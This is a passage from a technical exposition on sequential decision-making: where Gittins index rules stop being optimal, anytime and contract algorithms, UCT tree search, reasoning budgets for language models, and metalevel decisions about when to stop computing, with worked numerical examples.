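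Results for very large numbers of arms don't guarantee anything about a problem with ten arms. For several classes of restless arms, Niño-Mora's review describes algorithms that guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible average reward, in one case almost half. In simulations, Whittle's rule often does far better than these guarantees. *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (2026) tests the rule on choosing which patients to support when there isn't enough capacity for all of them. The rule's reward was on average within 0.43 per cent of an upper bound on any policy's reward, and the worst gap was 1.34 per cent. Whittle's rule earned 10 to 15 per cent more than a rule that looks only at immediate benefit, which in the worst cases lost about a third of the reward.

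A few restless problems still have an exact index. In *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2013), a risky option improves while the agent uses it and deteriorates while the agent uses a safe one, as a skill might. An agent that stops using the risky option has even less reason to return to it later, so stopping is permanent, as it is for an ordinary arm.

### When switching costs money

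In the casino argument, the gambler always moves to the arm with the highest charge. If each move carries a penalty, frequent moves may no longer be worthwhile. The penalty also makes an arm more attractive when the gambler is already on it, so an index has to account for whether the arm is in use.

Banks and Sundaram (1994) proved in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* that no such index is optimal in general, even when every switch has the same cost. Their counterexample has a discount factor of 0.5 and a switching cost of 0.5. A good arm gives a reward of 1 in every round and a bad arm gives 0, and the agent learns which type an arm is after playing it once. The agent is at arm X, which is good with probability 3/17, and can switch to arm Y, which is good with probability 0.54.

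Any optimal index must rank these arms correctly against guaranteed rewards, so it must score staying at X at 0.300 and moving to Y at 0.302. An agent that follows the index therefore moves to Y, which is worth 0.58. But it would do better to play X once and move only if X turns out to be bad, which is worth about 0.592.

The score for Y is misleading because it includes the value of going back. An agent that leaves a sure payment of 0.302 and finds that Y is bad will pay 0.5 to return. An agent that leaves X won't pay to return, because X is not worth the cost of returning. The correct score for Y therefore depends on what the agent leaves behind, but an index for Y is computed from Y alone.

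Banks and Sundaram contrast this with Pandora's box, where the agent pays to open a box but can return to it for free. Because the agent pays this cost only once per box, the index theorem still holds.

Asawa and Teneketzis proposed two scores in 1996 for problems where every switch between arms has a cost. An arm in use gets its ordinary Gittins index, and an idle arm gets a separate "switching index". These scores only partly determine the optimal policy, according to *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits*. Computing both is equivalent to finding the Gittins index of an arm with twice as many states. This takes eight times as many operations as for the original arm if the method's running time grows as the cube of the number of states. The paper offers a faster method.

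### Deadlines and other forms of discounting

With a constant discount factor, postponing an arm by ten rounds scales down all its future rewards by the same factor, so the best time to stop playing it, counted from the first play, stays the same. A deadline changes this, because postponing the arm cuts off its last rewards.

With two undiscounted rounds left, flipping a coin with a uniform prior is worth as much as a sure payment of 5/9, or about 0.556, per round. With one round left, it is worth only 0.5. The coin's score therefore falls even if the agent spends the first of those rounds on something else, so even an ordinary coin no longer stays the same while it isn't being flipped.

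Recalculating every index for the number of rounds left gives the optimal policy when there is one unknown arm and a sure payment, but it can fail when there are several unknown arms. Take two new coins as an example. Coin A always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Coin B is fair with probability 5/7 and otherwise always lands heads. Each head gives a reward of 1, and there are two rounds. The table gives the expected total reward for each first choice, assuming the best second choice follows.

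| First choice | Only A and B available | A sure payment of 0.65 also available |
|---|---|---|
| Coin A | 1.321 | 1.325 |
| Coin B | 1.286 | 1.339 |
| Sure payment | – | 1.300 |

Adding the sure payment changes the best first choice from A to B, even though the sure payment is never the best first choice itself. It gives the agent a better option after B lands tails, when B's estimated chance of heads has dropped to 0.5. After A lands tails, the agent can already switch to B, so the sure payment adds little. No index calculated from each coin alone could produce this reversal. Berry and Fristedt showed in 1985 that the index theorem holds in full generality only for geometric discounting, in which the weight on rewards shrinks by the same factor at each step.

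The finite-horizon index is still a good rule. Lattimore (2015) studied it in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, for arms with normally distributed rewards. If the agent's estimate of an arm's average reward is $\nu$, with variance $\sigma^2$, and $m$ rounds remain, the index is

$$\nu+\sqrt{2\sigma^2\log\beta},$$

where $\beta$ grows roughly as $m/(\log m)^{3/2}$ when $m$ is large. The bonus for learning therefore shrinks as the agent becomes surer of the arm and as time runs out.

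Lattimore proved that when this strategy starts from a flat prior, its regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. No strategy that performs reasonably on every problem of this kind can improve on this growth rate by more than a constant factor. In simulations, the strategy was competitive with the leading alternatives, including the Bayesian optimal policy in small cases where Lattimore could compute it.

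### Arms that carry information about each other

Suppose a treasure worth 100 lies in one of ten boxes, each of which costs 5 to open. An eleventh box costs 1 to open and contains only a map showing where the treasure is. Each of the ten boxes has a Gittins index of 50, and the map has an index of −1 because it is worth nothing as a prize. An agent that follows the indices opens boxes until it finds the treasure. It opens 5.5 boxes on average, for an expected net reward of 72.5. An agent that opens the map box first gets a net reward of 94.

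The theorem does not apply here because opening one box changes what the agent believes about the others. An arm's state and its sequence of charges then depend on what the agent does with the other arms.

*Bayesian optimization* has this structure on a larger scale. It searches for the highest value of an unknown function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model as a function of its settings. Scully and Terenin describe it as a Pandora's box problem with a box for every possible input. Evaluating the function at one input gives the agent information about nearby inputs, where the function probably has similar values. Finding the optimal policy is intractable in almost all cases.

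An index rule is still easy to define. After each evaluation, the agent updates its beliefs about the whole function. It then treats each input as a closed box whose opening cost is the cost of evaluating the function there, and applies the usual index rule for Pandora's box. The rule uses what past evaluations have revealed about other inputs, but ignores what the next evaluation might reveal about them.

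Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, including Scully and Terenin, tested this rule in *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024). The rule matched or outperformed most of the methods they compared it with. Scully and Terenin reproduce results for three benchmark problems, each with 16 runs from random starting points. The rule and a minor variant performed best on two and were reasonably competitive on the third.

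The missing credit for information may matter less in such problems because an input worth evaluating for its own sake usually also reveals something about its neighbours. A smooth function has no close equivalent of the map. But no one has yet proved how far the rule can fall short of the best policy.

An index rule can remain optimal with some connections between arms, such as when success with one arm makes others available. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) extends this result to networks whose routes split and rejoin.

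### More than one way to play an arm

In Pandora's box, the agent has to open a box before taking it. With *optional inspection*, the agent may also take a box unopened, which saves the opening cost but means accepting whatever is inside. The agent can now either open or take a closed box, so each box is a small Markov decision process. An arm with a choice of actions is called a *superprocess* in the bandit literature.

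Whether the agent should open a box, take it unopened or leave it depends on the value $\alpha$ of the agent's best alternative. Box 1 from the earlier example costs 1 to open and holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Taking it unopened is worth 7, opening it and then choosing the better of the prize and the alternative is worth $6+\alpha/2$, and leaving it is worth $\alpha$. Box 2, which costs 1 to open and holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing, is worth 3.6 unopened and $2.6+0.8\alpha$ if the agent opens it.

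| Best action | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take it unopened | $\alpha$ below 2 | $\alpha$ below 1.25 |
| Open it | $\alpha$ from 2 to 12 | $\alpha$ from 1.25 to 13 |
| Leave it | $\alpha$ above 12 | $\alpha$ above 13 |

If the alternative is poor, the agent will want the box's contents almost regardless of what they are, so it has no reason to inspect them first. The Gittins indices are still 12 and 13, and the agent should leave a box alone when the alternative is worth more than that box's index. But the agent can no longer use an arm's index to decide how to play it, because the right action for one box depends on what the others offer.

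Suppose the agent has nothing in hand and only these two boxes to choose from. For each box, the standard index policy takes the action that would be best if the agent's alternative were worth exactly the box's index. Here that action is always to open the box. The policy opens box 2 first and, if it is empty, opens box 1, for an expected total of 7.4. But once box 2 turns out to be empty, looking inside box 1 cannot change the agent's decision, so taking box 1 unopened raises the expected total to 8.2.

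That mistake is easy to correct, but the order of the boxes can also be wrong. Suppose a safe box holds 10 with probability 0.8 and costs 0.7 to open, and a risky box holds 16 with probability 0.25 and costs 1.75 to open. Their indices are 9.125 and 9. An agent that opens the safe box first can expect at most 8.1. It can expect 8.25 if it opens the risky box first and, when that box is empty, takes the safe one without opening it. The safe box has the higher index, but it is more useful as an unopened fallback.

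Scully and Terenin's proof of the index theorem shows where the argument fails. It replaces each arm with a random number, the lowest index that the arm would reach if the agent played it to the end. When inspection is compulsory, box 1 has an index of 12 while closed and 14 or 0 once open, so its number is 12 or 0 with equal probability. For box 2 the number is 13 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 0. The value of the best policy is the expected maximum of these numbers. With 10 already in hand, that is

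$$\tfrac15\cdot13+\tfrac45\left(\tfrac12\cdot12+\tfrac12\cdot10\right)=11.4,$$

which agrees with the earlier comparison of every order and outcome.

With optional inspection, the same formula gives only an upper bound. Reaching that bound may require the agent to choose whether to open a box or take it unopened based on the values in the other boxes, which it doesn't yet know. For the safe and risky boxes, the bound is 8.275, slightly more than the 8.25 that the best policy earns.

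Hu Fu and colleagues proved that optional inspection is NP-hard, so no efficient rule can always be optimal unless P equals NP. An index policy remains optimal under a condition that Whittle identified in 1980. Each state of an arm must have one action that is at least as good as the arm's other actions, whatever the alternative is worth. The agent can then delete the other actions, which leaves an ordinary arm. Some useful classes of problem satisfy this condition, but a box with optional inspection does so only if opening it costs too much to ever be worthwhile.

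Approximate solutions cover more cases. An optimal policy for optional inspection has two phases, and in the second it follows the Gittins index. Finding the best time to switch phases is intractable, but researchers have used the two-phase structure to build polynomial-time algorithms that come as close to the optimum as desired. Other researchers simplify arms by deleting actions even when Whittle's condition fails. If the deletions reduce each arm's value by at most a certain fraction, in a suitably strict sense, an index policy for the simplified arms loses at most that fraction overall.

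### The case for using an index anyway

Scully and Terenin argue that index rules often lack an optimality theorem because the problem is rich, and that this alone is not a reason to reject them. The hardness results support this argument. When no efficient method can be exactly optimal, index rules should be judged against other practical rules, and they have done well in such comparisons.

Sometimes a change in the objective makes the index theory usable again. In a computer queue, the operator may care most about avoiding very long waits. A job's waiting time grows while the computer serves other jobs, so the jobs look like restless arms. Yu and Scully avoided this problem by replacing the discount factor with a number above 1, which makes the penalty for finishing a job grow exponentially with its delay. The growth factor is the same for every job, so the operator doesn't have to track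 each waiting time as part of a job's state. When extremely long jobs are rare enough, the resulting index policy makes the probability of very long delays as small as possible in the limit. This policy requires the operator to know each job's length in advance. For jobs of unknown length, a later extension was the first policy known to improve on first-come, first-served by this measure.

The evidence is a weaker guide to problems unlike these, because most of the successful tests use arms with known rules and a manageable number of states. Every index also depends on comparing an option with a sure alternative. That comparison works well when most of an option's value comes from its own rewards, but it can go badly wrong when the value comes from the option's effect on other options, as with the map or a step that takes the agent somewhere new.

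## Anytime algorithms and anytime planning

An agent that has no index to look up must plan, often without knowing how much time it has. An *anytime algorithm* suits this situation because the agent can interrupt it at any moment and get an answer, and the answer tends to improve with running time.

### Answers that improve with time

The term "anytime algorithm" comes from Dean and Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988), which describes a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but a correct answer that arrives too late is worthless. Objects are placed on the belt at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time for one object and sometimes has to deal with several at once.

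Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that a robot could suspend and resume with almost no overhead, that would give some answer whenever it stopped them, and whose answers would improve in a well-behaved way with more time. They described the improvement with a *performance profile*, a curve that gives the expected quality of the answer for each amount of computing time. An ordinary algorithm that returns nothing until it finishes has a profile with a single step. Many search and approximation methods have a profile that rises quickly at first and then flattens.

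Profiles let the robot divide its time between tasks. Suppose object A reaches the end of the belt in two seconds and object B in four. Successive seconds of analysis add 30 and 24 points to the robot's expected score for A, and 40, 35, 10 and 5 points for B. A robot that always works on whichever object brings the largest immediate gain spends the first two seconds on B. By then it has missed A, and it ends with 90 points. Dean and Boddy's method works backwards from the last deadline. Only B can use the last two seconds, so the method gives them to B, which adds 75 points. It then gives the first two seconds to A, because A's gains of 30 and 24 exceed the 10 and 5 still available from B, and this brings the total to 129.

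The method is optimal, up to the size of the time slices, when each further second on a task adds no more than the one before. The tasks must also be independent, so that the best response to one object doesn't depend on the response to another.

### The factor of four

Many algorithms must be given their running time in advance. A planner may choose a coarse map if it has ten seconds and a fine one if it has ten minutes, but it produces no useful result if stopped halfway through. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein called these *contract algorithms*, as opposed to *interruptible* ones. Contract algorithms are usually easier to write and maintain.

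An agent can turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one by running it repeatedly with longer and longer contracts. When the interruption comes, the agent uses the result of the longest contract it has finished. Russell and Zilberstein proposed contracts of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract ends. If that contract has length $2^n$, the time that has passed is almost

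$$1+2+4+\dots+2^n=2^{n+1}-1,$$

and the longest finished contract has length $2^{n-1}$. The ratio between the two is just under 4. For example, an interruption just before second 63 stops a contract of 32 seconds and leaves the agent with the result of a 16-second one.

The largest such ratio over all interruption times is the *acceleration ratio* of the schedule. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz, 2018) explains that it measures how much faster the processor would have to be to make up for not knowing the interruption time. If each contract is $b$ times as long as the last, the ratio is $b^2/(b-1)$, which is 4 for doubling and 4.5 for tripling. Making each contract only 1.5 times as long as the last also gives 4.5, because the agent then spends too much time on short runs.

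No fixed schedule can do better than 4 on a single processor, as Zilberstein et al. (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, established. The reason is easiest to see from the total time $S_i$ that has passed when contract $i$ ends. Just before contract $i+1$ ends, the longest finished contract has length $S_i-S_{i-1}$, so a schedule with ratio $r$ must satisfy

$$S_{i+1}\le r\,(S_i-S_{i-1}).$$

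Let $\rho_i=S_{i+1}/S_i$ be the factor by which the total time grows from one contract to the next. Dividing by $S_i$ gives $\rho_i\le r(1-1/\rho_{i-1})$. If $r=3.5$ and the first growth factor is 2, the next factor can be at most 1.75, then 1.5, then about 1.17, then 0.5. The total time cannot shrink, so a factor below 1 makes the schedule impossible. The same happens from any starting factor when $r$ is below 4, because $r(1-1/\rho)$ is then always smaller than $\rho$. At $r=4$, a constant factor of 2 works, which gives the doubling schedule.

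An agent can beat a ratio of 4 if it has more information, such as a forecast that the interruption will come at second 100. It can scale the doubling schedule so that a contract of length 50 ends exactly then, which gives a ratio of 2 if the forecast is right and still guarantees 4 if it is wrong. But Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) show in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* that this schedule is fragile. If the interruption comes a fraction of a second early, the agent has finished only the contract of length 25, and the ratio is back to almost 4. Aiming for second 90 is safer, because the agent then has a finished contract of length 45 at second 100, for a ratio of about 2.2, and can tolerate an interruption up to ten seconds early.

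If the forecast is a probability distribution over interruption times, the agent can always choose a doubling schedule that keeps the guarantee of 4 and has an average ratio of at most about 2.77. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, for the distribution that makes this average worst, small errors in the forecast worsen performance only slightly.

Randomness helps even without a forecast. Angelopoulos (2015), in *Further Connections Between Contract-Scheduling and Ray-Searching Problems*, analyses a schedule that multiplies all contract lengths by a random factor, so that no interruption time is bad for every draw. For a single problem, the ratio of the interruption time to the expected length of the longest finished contract is at most

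$$\frac{b^2\ln b}{(b-1)^2},$$

which has a minimum of about 2.46 when $b$ is near 3.5. The price is a worse result for unlucky draws, since a fixed schedule with that growth factor has a ratio of 4.9.

Running contracts for one problem on two processors also lowers the best ratio, to about 2.60, whereas sharing one processor between two problems raises it to 6.75. Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz point out that the higher figure can be misleading because it compares the schedule with an ideal agent that knows which problem it will have to answer and ignores the other. When both problems must be answered, the ideal agent must also split its time, and the gap between it and the schedule is much smaller.

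The factor of four applies to time, and its effect on quality depends on the performance profile. A run a quarter as long may be nearly as good if the profile has almost flattened by the time the agent needs an answer, but the loss can be large if the profile is still steep.

### Dividing time among linked modules

A robot's software usually consists of several algorithms, some of which use the output of others. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems that arise when several of these are anytime algorithms. Suppose a vision module builds a map and a planner then finds a route on it. The route can only be as good as the map, so its quality might be the product of the two modules' qualities.

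| Seconds | Vision quality | Planner quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With three seconds, the best split gives one to vision and two to the planner, for a quality of 0.30. With four seconds, each gets two (0.42), and with five, vision gets two and the planner gets three (0.525). A designer can work out these splits in advance and store them, which gives the combined system its own performance profile. The designer can then add a third module in the same way, without searching over every three-way split.

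The combined system is a contract algorithm even if both modules are interruptible. It needs the total time in advance to divide it between them, and if it is interrupted while the vision module is still running, it has no route to return. The doubling schedule can make the system interruptible again, but it may then take up to four times as long to reach the same quality.

### When to stop

Often nobody interrupts the agent, so it has to decide when further computation is no longer worth the delay. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) compares several ways of making this decision.

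Suppose an algorithm starts with a plan worth 50 points, and each step of computation subtracts 4 points from the final score. The first step always produces a plan worth 52 points. Each later step has a 50% chance of finding a plan worth 80 points, and otherwise changes nothing.

The agent could fix the running time in advance. The best choice here is three steps, which give an expected plan value of 73, or 61 after the deduction for computation. A fixed running time works well when the algorithm's progress is predictable, but here the agent sometimes runs a third step after it has already found the best plan, and sometimes stops just before finding it.

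An agent that *monitors* the computation can respond to what has happened so far. The simplest monitoring rule, which Hansen and Zilberstein call myopic, continues only if one more step would gain more points than it loses. It does badly here because the first step gains 2 points and loses 4, so the agent stops at once with 50.

Hansen and Zilberstein's own method also counts the value of later choices. It needs a more detailed profile, which gives the probability $\Pr(q'\mid q)$ of reaching quality $q'$ after one more step from quality $q$. If $U(q,t)$ is the value of acting at time $t$ on an answer of quality $q$, after subtracting the cost of time, then the best achievable value is

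$$V(q,t)=\max\Big\{U(q,t),\ \sum_{q'}\Pr(q'\mid q)\,V(q',t+1)\Big\}.$$

The agent stops when the left-hand term is at least as large as the right-hand term. In the example, an agent with a plan worth 52 should keep going until it finds the one worth 80. That takes two steps on average, so the position is worth $80-8=72$. Reaching this position from 50 subtracts another 4 points, leaving 68, compared with 61 for the best fixed running time and 50 for the myopic rule.

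The myopic rule is optimal if evaluating it takes negligible time and if a further step, once it stops being worthwhile, never becomes worthwhile again. A profile with diminishing returns satisfies the second condition if the penalty for each further step never falls. The example violates it because the profile is almost flat at the start and then becomes steep. Hansen and Zilberstein report the same problem in an algorithm for probabilistic inference, whose expected improvement was flat in the near term but substantial after some steps.

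The full calculation takes time proportional to $m^2n$ for $m$ quality levels and $n$ time steps, or about a million operations for 100 of each. A designer can do it in advance, so the running agent only has to look up whether to continue. If checking the answer takes significant time, the method can also set how long the agent waits between checks.

A harder practical problem is that the agent may not know how good its current answer is. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. A tour of length 260 is excellent if the shortest possible tour is 250 and very poor if it is 100, but the agent doesn't know the shortest length. It has to estimate the quality of its tour, for example from a lower bound on that length.

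### Planning with a simulator

These methods treat the algorithm as a black box. For an agent in a Markov decision process (MDP), the algorithm is usually a search through possible futures. The standard methods for solving an MDP compute a value for every state, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. But the agent only needs a good action for its current state. If it has a simulator, which takes any state and action and returns a reward and a sampled next state, it can look ahead from the current state.

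Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng developed a method called *sparse sampling* in 1999. The planner simulates each action a fixed number of times from the current state, then repeats this from every resulting state until it reaches a chosen depth. It then works backwards from that depth, estimating the value of each action as the average, over its samples, of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The value of a state is the value of its best action.

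The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states, for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. If values lie between 0 and 1, the average of ten samples has a standard error of at most 0.16, whether an action has three possible outcomes or three billion. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that with enough samples and depth, the chosen action is close to optimal.

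However, the computation required grows exponentially with depth. With two actions and ten samples of each, every level multiplies the number of simulated states by 20, so there are $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$, at depth ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards beyond the tenth step can still make up 35 per cent of the total. Reducing that share to 1 per cent takes 44 steps and about $10^{57}$ simulated states.

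Some of this growth is unavoidable without further knowledge of the problem. Suppose a tree has forty successive left-or-right choices, and only one of the $2^{40}$ possible endings gives a reward. A planner with no information except the simulator's output has to try half of the endings on average, more than 500 billion, before it finds the right one. It can do better only on problems where early results indicate where to search.

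### How UCT searches

Sparse sampling spends as much computation on bad actions as on promising ones. It is also a contract algorithm, because the planner must choose the depth and the number of samples beforehand. In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced *UCT* (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which is interruptible and concentrates on actions that have done well so far. UCT runs many simulations from the current state and keeps a tree of the states it has visited. Each simulation has four steps.

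1. Starting from the current state, the planner moves down the tree. In each state it first tries any action it hasn't tried there. Otherwise it chooses the action with the highest score
$$\bar x_a+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}},$$
where $\bar x_a$ is the average total reward that followed action $a$ in earlier simulations, $n_a$ is the number of times it tried $a$ in this state, $N$ is the number of visits to the state, and $c$ is a constant that controls exploration.
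2. When the simulation reaches a state that isn't in the tree, the planner adds it.
3. From there, a simple default policy, such as choosing actions at random, plays on to the end or to a fixed depth.
4. The planner updates the counts and averages of every action it took in the tree.

When time runs out, the planner takes the action with the best average in the current state, or the one it tried most often.

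The score treats each state as a bandit problem, even though simulated trials use only computation. Suppose a state has had 100 visits and $c=1$. Action A has an average of 0.6 over 80 tries, and action B has 0.5 over 20 tries. Their scores are about 0.84 and 0.98, so the planner tries B next. If B keeps doing worse, its bonus shrinks with each try until A has the higher score.

The averages are misleading at first, because they include simulations in which the planner chose badly further down the tree. But $\ln N$ grows without limit, so the planner keeps trying every action. As the deeper choices improve, the averages above them approach the true values. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for a fixed depth, the probability of choosing the wrong action in the current state falls to zero as the number of simulations grows.

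Even with this guarantee, the agent may have to wait an astronomically long time. Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos constructed an example in 2007 that works like a corridor with exits. Suppose there are twenty exits. The first gives a reward of 0.95, the second 0.90, and so on down to the twentieth, which gives 0. Walking past all of them gives 1. Until a simulation reaches the end, each step further along the corridor appears to lead to a lower reward.

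Let $c=1$, and suppose that the planner and its default policy always try the nearest exit first. Leaving at an exit then looks better than walking on by at least 0.05, so the planner walks on only when the bonus makes up the difference. That requires

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}\ge 0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ge e^{n/400},$$

where $n$ is the number of times it has already walked on from that position. If the next position needs many visits, this one needs exponentially more.

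At the last exit, two visits are enough to discover the prize. The required number at least doubles with each position further back, because the planner takes the exit at least as often as it walks on. Eleven positions back, it is 4,096. Beyond that, the exponential determines the number. The next position back needs nearly 28,000 visits and the one behind that more than $10^{30}$, which is still six positions from the start of the corridor. The corridor has only 21 ways out, so a planner that tried each of them once would find the best one after 21 simulations.

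In this example, an agent that takes the first exit loses only 0.05. If every exit gives half as much reward, the same problem arises in a long enough corridor, and the agent loses more than half of the available reward. UCT is therefore a good choice when good paths look good early, but its convergence theorem doesn't protect an agent whose best plan starts with a long series of apparent losses.

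### Reasoning budgets in language models

A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering uses more computation the more it writes. One can stop the reasoning at any point and make the model answer, so it has a performance profile over the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of time.

The distinction between contract and interruptible algorithms applies here too. In 2025, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained a model that is given a length in its instructions and rewarded based on both answering correctly and keeping to that length, which makes it a contract algorithm. The same year, Penghui Qi and colleagues aimed for an interruptible algorithm. Their training method cuts the reasoning off at randomly chosen budgets, prompts the model for an answer at each cut, and rewards correct answers.

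The choice of reward matters because the model with the best final answers may do poorly at every shorter budget. Suppose one model answers 10, 20, 50 and 90 per cent of questions correctly after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and another answers 40, 60, 75 and 85 per cent. A reward for the final answer alone favours the first model. If all four budgets are equally likely, the second is much better, averaging 65 per cent against 42.5. Rewards at several cut-off points also show which parts of the reasoning helped, whereas a single reward at the end applies to the whole text.

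### When the planner is still learning

Anytime planning relies on an accurate simulator, a stable performance profile and a known penalty for delay. An agent that is still learning may have none of these.

Such an agent has to learn its simulator from experience. The simulator will be wrong in places, so more search can make decisions worse. Suppose the agent knows one plan well and correctly values it at 0.6. It also has ten unfamiliar plans, each worth 0.5, but its simulator misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent has time to consider only the familiar plan, it chooses a plan worth 0.6. If it considers all eleven, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one unfamiliar plan looks better than 0.6, and it then chooses a plan worth 0.5. With a thousand unfamiliar plans, this is almost certain. The search still finds the best plan according to the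 simulator, but it loses the defining property of an anytime algorithm because its answers get worse with more time.

Performance profiles have a similar weakness, because designers usually estimate them from past runs. *Adaptive Metareasoning for Bounded Rational Agents* argues that relying on work done in advance imposes assumptions that limit the methods' practical use. In the stopping example, each step after the first had an even chance of finding the plan worth 80. If the agent moves on to harder problems and the chance drops to one in ten, the old stopping rule makes it give up 44 points on average to find that plan. This leaves it with 36 points, compared with 50 if it had stopped at once.

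Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein respond in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* by predicting an algorithm's progress while it runs. This reduces the dependence on old data, but a prediction based only on the current run can still miss a sudden improvement after a flat stretch. The agent also sees the profile only up to the point where it stops. If it always stops at 50, it never finds out that the plan worth 80 has become easier to reach, just as an agent that abandons a good coin after an early tails never finds out that the coin is good. To keep its profile up to date, the agent must sometimes compute for longer than seems worthwhile.

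The loss from delay also changes as the agent learns, because it includes the reward the agent could have earned by acting instead. If each step of computation takes two seconds and the agent earns 2 points per second when it acts, it loses 4 points per step, as in the example, and should keep looking for the better plan. Once it has learned to earn 10 points per second, it loses 20 points per step and should stop at once.

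That conclusion reverses again if the agent can store the plan and reuse it. Finding the plan worth 80 takes three steps on average, which deducts 60 points at the higher rate per step. The plan then adds 30 points each time the agent uses it, or 3,000 points over a hundred similar tasks. How much the agent should compute now therefore depends on how often the task will recur and whether the plan will still work when it does.

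## Deciding what to compute and when to stop

The stopping rules for anytime algorithms apply to a single computation that the agent can only continue or end. A game-playing program can also choose which of its possible moves to simulate and how many times. A *metalevel decision* is a choice of what to compute next or whether to stop computing and act. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of these decisions around 1990 and applied it to a program that plays the board game Othello. Hay and colleagues later restated the theory as a Markov decision process and proved properties of its optimal policies.

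### The metalevel decision problem

In this model, the agent chooses one of several options and receives its payoff once. Before choosing, it can run computations, such as simulations of what each option might lead to. Each computation returns a random result and subtracts $c$ from the agent's total payoff. The state $s$ is the list of results so far, and $\mu_i(s)$ is the expected payoff of option $i$ given those results. If the agent stops in state $s$, it takes the option with the highest expected payoff, $\max_i\mu_i(s)$. Otherwise, it runs another computation, loses another $c$, and moves to a new state $s'$ that includes the new result.

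If the agent runs $N$ computations before it stops, its policy is worth

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\mu_i(S_N)-cN\Big],$$

where $S_N$ is the state in which it stops. $N$ can be random, because the agent may decide whether to continue after seeing each result.

The *value of computation* measures how much the agent gains by running a computation $E$ instead of stopping:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(E,s)=\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big]-c-\max_i\mu_i(s).$$

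Here $V^*(s')$ is the most the agent can expect from state $s'$ onwards if it makes every later metalevel decision optimally. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and stop when none has a positive value.

Finding $V^*$ requires considering everything the agent might compute later. Russell and Wefald avoided this by assuming that the agent will stop after the next computation. This assumption replaces $V^*(s')$ with $\max_i\mu_i(s')$ and gives the *myopic* value of computation.

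Suppose the agent must choose once between a sure payment of 0.5 and a coin flip that pays 1 on heads, with a uniform prior on the probability of heads. Before choosing, it can simulate the coin at a cost of 0.001 per flip. One simulated flip raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.583 before subtracting that cost, so the simulation is worthwhile.

The myopic rule then stops, whatever the result. After heads, a second heads would leave the agent's choice unchanged, and tails would only lower the estimate to 0.5, equal to the payment. Neither result would improve the choice, so the myopic value of another flip is −0.001. The same is true after tails. The myopic rule earns 0.582 after costs. An agent that flips nine times before choosing would earn about 0.605, because several flips together can change its choice.

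### How much computation is worthwhile

Hay and colleagues proved that the myopic rule may stop computing too early but never too late. The rule continues only when computing once more and then stopping is better than stopping now. Having the option to continue after that computation can only add to the gain, so the optimal policy would also continue.

If the myopic rule would stop in the current state and in every state the agent could reach from there by computing further, the optimal policy stops too. In the coin example, the myopic rule stops after one heads but would continue after one heads and one tails, so the condition does not yet hold.

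It must hold eventually, because each flip moves the estimate less than the one before. With a sure payment of $m$ and $n$ flips so far, another flip can raise the expected payoff by at most

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}.$$

The gain from a flip is largest when the estimate equals the payment. Once this maximum gain falls to $c$, no later flip can be worthwhile by itself, so the agent should stop. The optimal policy therefore never makes more than $m(1-m)/c-3$ flips, which is 247 for $m=0.5$ and $c=0.001$. A computer can find this policy by working backwards from the limit, in time that grows with $1/c^2$.

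A separate result limits the average number of computations in any problem of this kind. The *value of perfect information* is how much the agent's expected payoff would rise if it learned every option's true value without computing. The optimal policy runs at most this value divided by $c$ computations on average, since otherwise the agent would lose more by computing than it could gain. An agent that knew the coin's bias would expect a payoff of 0.625, up 0.125 from now, so it should run at most 125 simulations on average.

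That limit applies to the average, and a particular run can exceed it. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the number of computations has no upper limit. The sure payment is again 0.5, but the agent knows that the coin's bias is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each heads doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tails halves them, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails.

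When each flip reduces the agent's utility by 0.005, the best policy is to keep flipping until one side has come up two more times than the other. When the counts are equal, the next two flips make them equal again with probability $2\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac49$. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, which doesn't affect their argument.) The agent is then as uncertain as it was at the start and should continue for the same reason. It needs 3.6 flips on average, but it needs more than 20 about three times in 10,000.

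An agent should sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. In this example, perfect information is worth only 0.083, and an agent that has seen nine heads and nine tails has already spent 0.09. It should still continue, because it cannot recover what it has spent and the next flips are worth as much as the first ones were.

### Why a simulation is not a bandit trial

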